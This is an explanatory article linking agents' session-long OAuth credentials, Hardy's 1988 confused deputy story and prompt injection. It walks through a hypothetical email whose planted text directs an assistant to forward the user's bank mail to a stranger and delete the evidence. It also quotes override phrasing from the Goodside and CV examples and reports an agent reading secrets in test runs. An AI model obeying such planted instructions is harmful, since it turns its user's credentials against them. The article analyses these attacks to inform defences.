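# Session-long credentials in AI agents, the confused deputy problem and prompt injection

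## How does an AI agent come to hold a credential for a whole session?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or clicking a button on a web page, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. To act on a person's accounts, the agent needs a credential, a secret or token that a service accepts as proof of authority. People usually supply the credential once, when they connect the agent to an account or log in through a browser that the agent will operate, and the agent uses it for everything it does in that account.

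Agents also read text written by strangers. An email, a web page or a shared document can contain sentences that the model treats as instructions, and an agent that follows them acts with its user's authority. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone else gets it to use its own authority for their ends. The term comes from Norm Hardy, who described a compiler with this flaw in 1988.

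In a hypothetical example, an email assistant has permission to read, send and delete its user's mail, and the user asks it to summarise this month's invoices. Google makes these permissions available to developers of Gmail applications.

### The agent loop, and where the credential sits

The language model in such an assistant only produces text. A separate piece of software, the host program, carries out the actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle between the two. For the invoices, it would run roughly as follows.

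1. The host program sends the model the user's request, together with a list of available tools and the arguments that each tool takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request, or tool call. It contains the name of a tool, say a mail search, and arguments such as the word "invoice" and a range of dates.
3. The host program extracts the arguments, queries the mail service and receives the matching messages.
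4. The host program sends the model the conversation so far, with the messages added at the end.
5. The model replies with another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats, or with the finished summary.

According to Anthropic, "the model never runs anything on its own." It receives a tool's description and whatever the host program sends back, but not the tool's code. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers act as the host and may run several rounds of tool calls before the developer's application receives a reply.

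According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool call contains an identifier (used later to match the call to its result), the tool's name and the input. It has no place for a password, and the credential is kept elsewhere, in a location that depends on the product. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports that, for agents that run in the cloud, the host's environment often holds keys and tokens as secret files or as environment variables, which are named values that any program running there can read. Under the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a tool server that runs on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the environment. For a remote server that requires authorisation, the client attaches a token to each web request. An agent that works through a browser relies on whatever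 logins the browser already has.

The host program attaches the credential to the calls that the model proposes, so the model can use a credential that never appears in its context. Keeping the credential out of the context prevents the model from repeating it, but does not limit what the credential can do once the host program attaches it to a call.

Whether the credential stays hidden from the model also depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can run shell commands can often print the environment variables and read the keys. Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, one of which ran shell commands, and tested, among other things, whether it would access secrets in its environment. Without a defence, it behaved unsafely in all ten runs of that scenario. We can't estimate a rate for commercial products from ten runs of one deliberately exposed design, but the runs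 do show that the host's designer has to build the separation between model and credential.

### What the service checks

When the search request reaches the mail service, the service has to establish who or what is making it (authentication) and whether that party may perform this particular action (authorisation). The two are easy to confuse, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can pass the authentication check with a valid token and still lack its user's authority for what it is doing. They also note that four parties may be involved, more than in older software: the user who set the task, the model that picks the action, the host program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. The service deals directly only with the host program, so it receives the credential and the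 request but usually has no record of the conversation that led to the request.

Of the three common kinds of credential, the session cookie has been in everyday use the longest. After a person logs in, the website gives the browser a short piece of data, which the browser automatically attaches to later requests to the same site. If an agent uses that browser, the site can't distinguish it from the person who logged in.

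An API key is a fixed string that a service issues for use by software. It is a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever presents it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving such a key cannot tell a call from the intended agent apart from one made by a compromised host program or prompted by someone else's text. These keys tend to cover a whole account or endpoint, and they work until someone revokes them.

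OAuth is the more careful arrangement and the usual way to connect an assistant to a mailbox. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the standard and describes the practice it replaced, in which people gave their password to the outside application. The application then had access to everything indefinitely, and people could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application. OAuth instead gives the application a separate credential with its own limits.

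In the invoice case, the user first presses a button to connect the assistant to the mailbox. The host program sends the user's browser to the mail provider's authorisation server, which checks the user's identity itself, so the assistant never learns the password. The server then displays a consent screen listing scopes, the sets of actions and resources that the credential will permit. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short code. The host program exchanges the code for an access token, a string that grants those scopes for a limited period. The host program then sends the token with each request, and the mail service checks it before answering.

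Access tokens expire, but the authorisation server may issue a refresh token along with the first access token. When the mail service rejects an expired access token, the host program presents the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one. None of the steps Hardt gives for this renewal involves the user. A short lifetime therefore protects more against a thief who has copied an access token than against misuse of the assistant, because the assistant can keep renewing its access until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it.

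An agent holds a session-scoped credential when the user grants it once and it works for every action until the session ends. The session may be an afternoon in a browser or many months of a connected mailbox. The Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the client to send its authorisation with every web request, even when the requests belong to the same logical session. The server can therefore check the token hundreds of times in a day, although the user approved its use only once.

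### Consent to tasks that nobody has thought of

A scope specifies which operations an application may perform, but not for what purpose. Google offers one Gmail scope for viewing messages and settings, one for sending mail, and one for reading, composing and sending mail but not permanently deleting messages without passing them through the trash. The widest scope adds permanent deletion. No Gmail scope limits an application to "this month's invoices", "messages from suppliers" or "replies to people the user already writes to".

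The summary alone would need only the viewing scope, though even that would open the whole mailbox. But the developer has to choose the scopes before the user has set any task, and a product sold as a general email assistant will eventually have to send and delete messages. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope possible. This is good advice, and it is mostly sufficient for a photo printer or a calendar widget. For a general assistant, however, the narrowest sufficient scope has to cover every task that any user might reasonably ask for, so it is much wider than any single task requires.

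Consent at connection time made more sense for the programs OAuth was designed for. Hardt's example is a printing service that asks for access to a person's stored photographs. The person can guess what the service will do with them, because it does much the same thing each time. An agent, by contrast, works out its actions as it goes. Surapani and colleagues draw this contrast with the service accounts that companies have long given to their software, which run a stable program against resources fixed in advance. A user who connects the assistant on Monday to tidy up newsletters has also, without thinking about it, authorised its work on Thursday's invoices and any later tasks.

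The user's later instructions, such as "Summarise this month's invoices", do not narrow the grant, because the mail service never receives them. Surapani and colleagues call this a semantic gap. An ordinary permission to send email does not specify the task, the permitted recipients or the limits on content. The ordinary scopes on a consent screen cannot describe a single transaction, though newer extensions to OAuth can.

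An agent's abilities can also grow after the user has approved the agent. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that somebody approved for reading a calendar and that later gains tools for email, files or payments. The agent can now do more, though nobody has rewritten its program, and they argue that adding a tool should require fresh approval. The extreme version of that rule would be a consent screen before every action, which would remove much of the convenience of having an agent. Goel also notes that people grow tired of constant approval requests.

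### Ambient, session-long and broad authority

Security researchers describe much of the authority that agents use as "ambient". *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is a program opening a file on a Unix system. The program supplies the file's name and specifies read or write access, but it presents no credential and does not indicate which of its permissions it is relying on. The operating system allows or refuses the call based on the account the program is running under. The paper compares this to a building that has doors but no keys, where each door opens for the people entitled to pass.

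A tool call works in the same way. The model names an operation and an object, such as "send" and a recipient's address, and the host program supplies the permission. The host program does select a credential, because it puts a particular token into its request to the mail service. With OAuth, authority is therefore typically ambient between the model and the host program but explicit between the host program and the service. Browser logins are ambient at both steps. MIT's course notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* list web cookies and Unix user identities as standard examples of ambient authority.

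Writers on agents often use "ambient" more broadly. Goel includes breadth, describing ambient authority as extending beyond an agent's intended scope. Surapani and colleagues also include duration, writing that unscoped delegation grants ambient authority that is reusable across tasks. In the invoice case, the assistant's calls name no permission, and its access outlasts the task and covers far more than invoices. But each of these three properties can occur without the others.

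Authority can be ambient and still be brief and narrow. Suppose an administrator runs a program under a new account that can open only the file the program needs, and removes the account as soon as the program finishes. The authority is ambient because the program opens the file by name, without choosing a permission. But an attacker who took control of the program would have access to only that file, for perhaps a second.

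Authority can last a long time without being ambient or broad. A logging program, for example, may open its log when the computer starts and write to it for months. When it opens the log, it receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for that one open file. The authority isn't ambient, because the program has to pass the descriptor with each write and so selects its authority every time. It isn't broad either, because the descriptor gives access only to the log.

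A token can be too broad even if it expires quickly and the caller has to attach it deliberately. For example, a token that opens an entire mailbox for a single export and then stops working is much too broad if the task needs only three messages.

The distinction matters because removing one of these properties can leave the others unchanged. For example, Google has a scope that lets an add-on view messages only while the add-on is running. This limits how long the add-on has access, but the add-on can still read messages unrelated to its task. A read-only scope prevents sending and deleting, but the access may last for a year.

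### Instructions from a stranger

This would matter little to the user if the model took instructions only from the user. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore those directions and produce a different phrase, and the model did so. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for the attack and attributed it to developers joining their own instructions and somebody else's text into one string. He first hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data separately, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with language models as then designed.

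In Goodside's examples, the person typing the text was also the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker has no access to the model and plants the text where an application is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built on GPT-4. They identified email as a natural route, because anyone can send a message to an assistant that reads its user's inbox. They also anticipated assistants that would read instructions in one email, look up personal data and send it out in another.

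Prompt injection works because of how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. He adds that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour its proper instructions, or mark outside text as data. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't create the missing boundary.

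The assistant searches for invoices, and the host program returns a dozen messages to the model. One is from a stranger and has "invoice" in its subject line. Below a plausible list of charges, it contains instructions for any automated assistant to forward the user's latest bank correspondence to an outside address and then delete the message.

The model may ignore the paragraph. If it treats the paragraph as an instruction, it requests a search for messages from the bank and then a call to the sending tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient. Both calls have the same form as the search for invoices. The host program extracts the arguments, attaches the access token that the user approved when connecting the mailbox, and sends the requests to the mail service. The requests are valid because the token is genuine, has not expired, and covers both reading and sending mail.

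## What was the confused deputy problem of 1988?

In the 1970s, Norm Hardy saw an operating system accept a request much like the stranger's in the invoice example. He described the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, published in October 1988. By then he was a senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was built around the solution he recommends.

### A compiler at Tymshare

Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story" in which he changed inessential details. The events took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He dates them to about eleven years before he wrote, which would be around 1977, though some retellings give other dates.

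Tymshare's customers could run a Fortran compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also made the compiler record which features of the language people used. It saved these statistics in a file named (SYSX)STAT, and the programmers wrote that name into the compiler's code. To let the compiler write to this file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory.

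The same directory contained (SYSX)BILL, the file that held the company's billing information. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a licence to write to files in that directory, the operating system opened it. Tymshare lost the billing data when the debugging output overwrote it. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm, but the result would have been the same either way.

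Many later versions simplify the story. In *The Confused Deputy*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, the compiler's ordinary work includes updating the billing file. Miller and colleagues tell it in much the same way, and say in a footnote that their simplification doesn't affect the point. That is mostly true, but it leaves out a second mistake in the original. Hardy's compiler never needed to write to BILL, and could do so only because its licence covered a whole directory.

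A licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing data, but a customer could still have named STAT as the destination for debugging output and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds readers who try their own solution that it must protect STAT too.

### Checking the file name

Hardy considers three ways to fix the problem by having the compiler check the file name before it opens the file, and he rejects all three.

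- **Refuse files in another directory.** Customers had good reasons to send output to a different directory, and this check would take away a useful feature.
- **Refuse files in SYSX.** The name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. Someone with legitimate access to SYSX might also want the output there.
- **Refuse BILL.** The directory contained other sensitive files, so somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

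The second check shows most clearly that a name is the wrong thing to inspect, because the same name, (SYSX)BILL, is acceptable from an administrator who has access to the file and unacceptable from a customer who doesn't.

Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong, without being changed, when they gave the compiler its licence. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy thinks that even then it would not have been clear what to do.

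Changing the operating system's rules was no easier. Whenever Tymshare added a clause that let programs open some category of file, it created security holes in programs that had been safe, and whenever it added a restriction, legitimate programs stopped working. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for letting a program open a file, he needed fourteen boolean operators ("ands" and "ors").

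### Two sources of authority

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It had its licence, and it also had the authority of the customer who ran it. The programmers meant the compiler to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. But a request to open a file could not specify which authority the program was relying on, so the operating system allowed the request if either was sufficient.

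Tymshare then added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file using only the customer's authority. If the customer had named BILL as that file, the operating system would correctly refuse.

This fixed the compiler, but Hardy found it hard to extend to other cases. Some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities. He doesn't describe them, but one might be a program that reads one customer's file, writes to another's and keeps its own log. Tymshare also had separate mechanisms for authority over things other than files, and Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the new call to these. The changes the call required were also spread across the system.

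### One reference for naming and permission

Hardy also thought it a sign of poor design that the compiler had to be told which file to write to and separately authorised to write there. Writers on security call naming an object "designation" and distinguish it from "authority", the permission to act on it. In the billing incident, the customer supplied the designation and Tymshare's licence supplied the authority, so the compiler overwrote BILL although nobody with the right to do so had asked it to.

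Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and authorises its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file, to use when writing its statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler would not need the textual name of either file, and the operating system would not need to look up anyone's permissions when the compiler wrote to the files.

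A customer without access to BILL or STAT has no capability to either file, and so can't give one to the compiler. The compiler has its own capability to STAT, but the customer can't direct debugging output there by typing a name. A careless programmer could still make the compiler write debugging output to the wrong capability, but that would be an ordinary bug. It would affect every customer's output, and testing would probably reveal it.

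An ordinary computer can do much of this with Unix file descriptors. In UT Austin's version of the fix, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the customer's authority, it cannot open BILL, so the compiler never receives a descriptor for that file.

Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties that Hardy's solution combines, one of which is the absence of ambient authority. In their analogy of doors and keys, a compiler has one key for its own records and another from the customer. It can keep the two apart only if its programmer is careful. A program that tries every key it has until a door opens can still become a confused deputy.

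The second property, "no designation without authority", is stronger. If nobody can name a file without also passing on permission to use it, the compiler can never use its own permission on a file that a customer named. Any system with this property also lacks ambient authority, because a program selects the authority it will use when it names a file.

Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. He reports that their capability systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. But he was describing his own company's product, and the paper includes no measurements.

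### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a proposal for controlling how authority passes between programs, states the problem formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation, such as writing, and r is a resource, such as a file. Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a party p has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

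1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U);
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D);
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

In Hardy's story, U is the customer, D is the compiler and (o, r) is (write, BILL). The customer lacked this privilege, but the compiler had it through its licence. The customer named BILL as the debugging file, and the compiler overwrote it. If an administrator with access to BILL had made the same request, the first condition would have failed. The data would still have been lost, but through the administrator's own mistake.

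Taken literally, the four conditions also cover the compiler's proper work. Customers aren't allowed to write to STAT, but the compiler is, and it does so each time a customer runs it. Gallo therefore refines the definition by also asking whether the request designated the target and whether the requester was entitled to bring the action about. The compiler's routine update of STAT is acceptable because the customer did not choose that file. A payment service that moves money for a customer is also acceptable because the customer is entitled to cause the payment, despite being unable to operate the bank's systems directly.

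Under the refined definition, a deputy is confused when it applies its authority to a target the requester chose, for an action the requester was not entitled to cause. Writing debugging output to BILL or STAT fits this definition. The refinement makes the definition more accurate but harder to apply, because someone has to decide what each requester is entitled to cause.

### Can access-control lists solve the problem?

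Most operating systems protect files with access-control lists. Each resource has its own list of who may use it and how. Hardy asserts that such lists do not solve the problem and leaves the proof as an exercise for the reader.

One reason to doubt him is that access-control lists and capabilities seem to record the same facts, but Miller and colleagues object that this comparison omits how a program refers to a file. The comparison uses a table with a row for each user, a column for each file and the permitted operations in the cells. An access-control list is one column, and a user's list of capabilities is one row. But an access-control list contains references to users, so a program needs some other way of naming the file, usually a path, and the path carries no permission. Miller and colleagues conclude that no system of access-control lists can have the property of "no designation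 without authority".

On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but called it a polemic, and complained that they answer claims about what capabilities can't do by extending the model. The paper does compare capability systems with access-control lists partly as people have built them, and it labels several of the differences "in practice". This complaint applies less to the argument about designation, because that argument depends on what an access-control list contains.

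A more practical reply is that the compiler should have used the customer's identity while writing the customer's file, so that it had only the customer's permissions. *User and Process Identity in Access Control* (Markowitz, 2003), a term paper that reviews the debate, describes the standard Unix mechanism for this, setuid, which allows a program to run with the authorisation of a user other than the one who started it.

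This would have saved the billing file. The statistics file is harder to protect, because the compiler must be able to write to it but customers must not. The table shows whether each of six arrangements meets both requirements.

| Arrangement | Can a customer overwrite BILL by naming it? | Can a customer overwrite STAT by naming it? | Can the compiler record statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for all of SYSX (Hardy's case) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
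| Licence for STAT only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's identity throughout, STAT closed to customers | No | No | No |
| Customer's identity throughout, STAT open to customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's identity for the debugging file, compiler's own for STAT | No | No | Yes |
| A capability for each file | No | No | Yes |

Using the customer's identity throughout therefore fails, whichever way Tymshare sets the permissions on STAT. Switching identity for each file works, but only if the programmer selects the right identity every time the compiler opens a file. This is the same idea as switching hats, which Hardy agreed would have protected BILL.

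MIT's course notes examine other Unix arrangements through the example of a modern compiler with a statistics file. If the compiler runs as the owner of that file, it has difficulty reading the customer's source code. If it runs as the administrator, it can open everything, but it must check whether the customer has permission to open each file, including permissions on every directory in the path. An attacker may also replace the file with a link to a different one after the check but before the compiler opens it.

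The notes also describe a small helper program that opens the statistics file and passes the open descriptor back to the compiler. A special group, with no other privileges, controls who may run the helper. This protects the statistics without giving the compiler broad permissions, but the descriptor then acts as a capability within a system of access-control lists.

An operating system with access-control lists can therefore protect this compiler, and Hardy's claim is too strong if he meant otherwise. How well the repairs extend to more complicated cases is still disputed. Markowitz notes that Jonathan Shapiro, one of Miller's co-authors, had claimed, without giving an example, that setuid fails in versions with more than two subjects. *ACLs Don't* (2009), from HP Laboratories, gives a general reason, which is that information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass from one party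 to the next. Its examples include cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another.

Markowitz favours combining the two, suggesting access-control lists for people, who change slowly and can identify themselves, and capabilities for programs, which start and stop constantly. Hardy was more sceptical, writing that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms had suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the advantages.

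### Influence without naming a file

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk use a mathematical model of a small programming language to show that capabilities have a limit of their own. Their definition of the attack is broader than Gallo's. In their model, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected location an attacker cares about, the attacker can't affect the final value there or could have written that value directly.

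Capabilities stop the compiler attack in this model because the attacker can't obtain a reference to the protected file to pass to the compiler. They don't stop an attack in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what the deputy writes. In one example, a privileged program copies a value from a location the attacker controls into one the attacker can't write to. The attacker therefore decides what goes into the protected location without ever naming it.

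Even with capabilities, a customer could still influence the contents of Hardy's statistics file by compiling thousands of programs full of one obscure feature. The compiler would then record misleading figures in the correct file. Some influence of this kind is legitimate. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the story, for instance, a longer source file may properly lead to a larger bill. They therefore let programmers mark, or "endorse", the parts of a program where such influence is acceptable.

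Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every such attack if privileged code, apart from the endorsed parts, never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. They concede that this restriction would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead track the provenance of each value, meaning whose data has affected it, and block a write to a protected location if a less privileged party has influenced the value. The complete version also tracks influence on which branches the program takes. It prevents all the attacks in their model without restricting what programs may contain, but it slows the programs down.

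Many of these cases would not count as confused deputies under Gallo's refined definition, because the attacker does not designate the target. Rajani and colleagues include them, and compare the copying example to SQL injection, in which a stranger's text reaches a database through a web server that has permission to change the database.

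## In what sense is a prompt-injected agent a confused deputy?

The case of the stranger's email has the same basic structure as the billing incident at Tymshare. The table pairs the corresponding parts of the two cases, counting the model and its host program together as the deputy.

| Part | Tymshare | The invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The Fortran compiler | The email assistant |
| Person steering it | A customer | The stranger who wrote the email |
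| Authority | A licence to write to files in SYSX | An access token for reading and sending mail |
| Source of the authority | Tymshare's programmers, for recording statistics | The user, for whatever tasks come up |
| Designation | The customer types (SYSX)BILL | The stranger describes the bank messages and gives an address |
| Existing check | Does the licence or the customer's own permission cover this file? | Is the token valid, and does it cover this operation? |
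| Missing check | May the person who named the file write to it? | May the person who chose the messages and the recipient have them sent? |

The assistant is also a confused deputy under Gallo's four conditions if U, the requester, is the stranger. The stranger is not allowed to forward the user's mail, the assistant is, the stranger sends a message, and the assistant forwards the mail as a result. The third condition is met only if read generously, because an email becomes a request to the assistant only when the model treats it as one. If U is instead the user, who did start the assistant, the first condition fails because users are allowed to forward their own mail.

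Hardy's compiler had two authorities, and Tymshare's first repair let it select the customer's weaker one. The assistant has no weaker authority to switch to, because it holds only the user's token and the stranger has no account in that mailbox. The nearest equivalent would be to take authority away while the model handles the stranger's text. David C reports a proposed rule that would do this by reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the content.

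### Two problems with one name

Some writers reserve the term for a different situation. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salary. The employee may not open the personnel database. The agent may, because it also does administrative work, and it runs the query. Siu and colleagues write permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) in R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and:

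1. (user, target) is not in R;
2. (agent, target) is in R.

Nobody has planted any text in this case. The employee has logged in and asks openly for something the employee may not have.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection separately. It also has two conditions:

1. at least one input that the agent followed as an instruction came from an unauthenticated source, such as a web page or an outside email;
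2. H(action) = 0, where H returns 1 if the action serves the task the user set, and 0 if it doesn't.

The second condition exists because agents should often follow instructions written by strangers. A user who asks for help with a recipe wants the agent to act on "bake at 350°F", even though the instruction comes from an unknown website. An earlier definition counted any outside prompt as an injection, so it would have classified the baking instruction the same way as an instruction to email out all the customer data.

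By these definitions, the attack on the invoice assistant is an injection but not a confused deputy, because the user has a right to the bank messages. Surapani and colleagues call it a confused deputy because the agent acts on the stranger's content with the user's authority. The disagreement is mostly about whom to count as the requester, and the broader usage seems reasonable as long as nobody assumes that the same fix will work for both kinds of attack.

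The salary problem has an old and fairly dependable fix. The agent should query the database with the employee's permissions instead of its own, so that the database rejects the query. This doesn't help with the invoices, because the token already carries only the user's permissions. A company may have both problems if its agent can access the personnel database and also reads mail from outside. Limiting that agent to the employee's permissions would protect the salaries from a planted instruction, but not the employee's own correspondence.

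Siu and colleagues also describe a case that their definitions handle badly. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe site contains an instruction to charge a particular one of the user's payment cards. They call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the user wanted to buy the ingredients. But under their formula, an action instructed by an unauthenticated source is secure whenever it serves the task, so this purchase would count as secure.

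The card example is arguably closer to Hardy's than the forwarded bank mail is. Hardy's compiler was supposed to write debugging output to a file, and the customer named the wrong one. Similarly, an assistant that pays invoices is supposed to send money to an account, and a forged invoice can supply the account number. Checking only whether the action suits the task would miss this, because the fault is in the file or account named.

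### Where the comparison fails

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between an agent and a deputy inside an operating system. The first is that a probabilistic procedure that depends on the prompt decides what an agent does. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten BILL every time a customer named it, so one test with that name would have exposed the fault. A model may ignore an injected instruction in nine trials and follow it in the tenth, so passing a test is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

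The second difference is that authority passes through several parties. At Tymshare, a single operating system could identify the customer, the program and the file. Surapani and colleagues describe a longer chain in which a user authorises one agent to summarise invoices, that agent reads a planted request for a payment, and it passes the request to a second agent that handles finance. If the first agent doesn't also pass on its read-only restriction, the second makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that an email prompted the call.

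The third difference is the form of the attacker's request. The customer typed a file name where the compiler expected one, whereas the stranger's request arrives inside material that the user has asked the assistant to read. The assistant can't do its job without reading that material.

Another difference matters more for the choice of remedy. The purposes of Hardy's compiler were fixed, but Hardy wrote that it "had no way of expressing these intents". Once Tymshare let the compiler select an authority, the programmers could write the right choice into the code, and no file name a customer typed could change it.

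Injected text alters the agent's choice of whose authority to use. Suppose the mail service let the assistant label each call as made for the user or for the author of an email. If the assistant's model took the stranger's paragraph as an instruction, the assistant could still label the resulting call as made for the user, because the stranger's text would be influencing the same model that chooses the label.

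Capabilities have the same problem. Suppose the host program replaced the mailbox token with a set of capabilities, one for each message and one for sending mail. The stranger has none and can't forge one, but can write "the latest bank correspondence", and the model can find the matching reference among those it already has. In Hardy's design, the compiler could do nothing with a name that a customer typed. But people want language models to turn loose descriptions into references to particular things, and a model can do that for the stranger's descriptions as well as the user's.

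Gallo models a program that has several sources of authority and a selection function that picks any source containing the requested privilege, regardless of which request led to the call. Gallo proves that a system which authorises calls by possession alone permits a confused deputy whenever a program can select in this way. Gallo accepts that the classical problem cannot arise if a capability arrives with a request and the program uses it only for that request. The problem returns when the program keeps the capability and can use it for something else, as an agent with a standing set of tools can.

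Surapani and colleagues are more optimistic about capabilities. They write that a strict capability design leaves no channel through which untrusted content can borrow unrelated authority, so the confused deputy cannot arise. This claim depends heavily on the word "unrelated". If the model has references only to three invoices, the stranger's text can't get it to read the bank messages, but if the task also requires a reference for sending mail to any address, the text can get the model to use that reference. The agent's limited access protects the user in the first case, and a narrow token would give much the same protection.

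Gallo's own remedy is to tie authority to causes. Each step in a chain may use only authority that was present in the request that started the chain, and may pass on the same amount or less. This rule correctly blocks the forwarding of the invoices if the forwarding counts as a consequence of the stranger's email, because the stranger had no authority over the mailbox. But the rule allows the forwarding if it counts as a consequence of the user's request for a summary and that request carried full authority over the connected mailbox.

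Someone therefore has to establish which text caused the call. Siu and colleagues name this task instruction attribution. They treat it as an ideal function, which defines what a defence would need to know, without claiming that anyone can compute it exactly. Tymshare's programmers could answer the equivalent question about the compiler by reading its code, but for an agent, the answer is implicit in the workings of a neural network, and existing defences only approximate it.

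### Prompt injection and SQL injection

In an article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against a different comparison, between prompt injection and SQL injection. He had noticed that many security professionals who have worked on websites assume the two are similar, and they know how to remove SQL injection flaws.

SQL injection exploits websites that insert a visitor's input, such as a surname, into a command written in SQL, the language of many databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer marks the place in the command where the surname belongs, and the database engine then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, even if it looks like a command. This works because the engine distinguishes commands, which it runs, from values, which it stores or uses.

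A language model has no such difference for a repair to enforce, so David C suggests treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. Hardy blamed the operating system, but David C locates the weakness in the deputy itself, so a better operating system would not remove it.

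Developers should rely mainly on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't involve a language model. They should distrust filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection altogether. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases, and took a decade of breaches to bring under control.

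Current models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but the claim that nobody will ever create a dependable one is a forecast. David C words it as such, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". We also cannot infer how often attacks succeed from the lack of a boundary, because a model without one could still ignore nearly every planted instruction in practice.

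### What the credential enables

In David C's main example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the injection has succeeded, even though the model has no credential or access to anyone's account and only produces a verdict.

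Session-long credentials therefore enable the actions that can follow a prompt injection, not the injection itself. If the user of the invoice assistant pastes the messages into a chat window instead of connecting a mailbox, the stranger's paragraph can still spoil the summary by adding a false invoice or leaving out a real one. But the model can't forward the bank correspondence, because the host program has no token to attach and the mail service would reject the request. Once the user connects the mailbox, the same susceptibility in the model can lead to a tool call, which the mail service carries out as an authorised action.

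A wrong output can do harm without a credential if a person acts on it, as the recruiter does by inviting the candidate, but then the person supplies the authority and has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent can also do harm through tools that need no credential. If it can fetch public web pages, it could reveal private text by putting it into an address that it requests. But an agent needs a credential to act inside somebody's account, and Surapani and colleagues conclude that the severity of an injection depends on the authority available at that moment rather than on how sophisticated the planted text is.

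### Can training and filters make models resistant?

Many developers hope to prevent the first step of the attack, in which the model obeys planted text. If that almost never happens, an agent with a broad token may be safe enough, much as people use email despite imperfect spam filters.

Serious work supports this hope. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models so that the company can find and fix weaknesses before release. The model learned by self-play, in which systems improve by competing with one another. OpenAI also reports that its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, meaning that the tests are now too easy to reveal much.

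A near-perfect score on a security test can mean that the model is strong or that the attacks are out of date. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) investigated the second possibility in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. The defences included special prompts, additional training and filters. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed collections of old attacks or generic automated ones.

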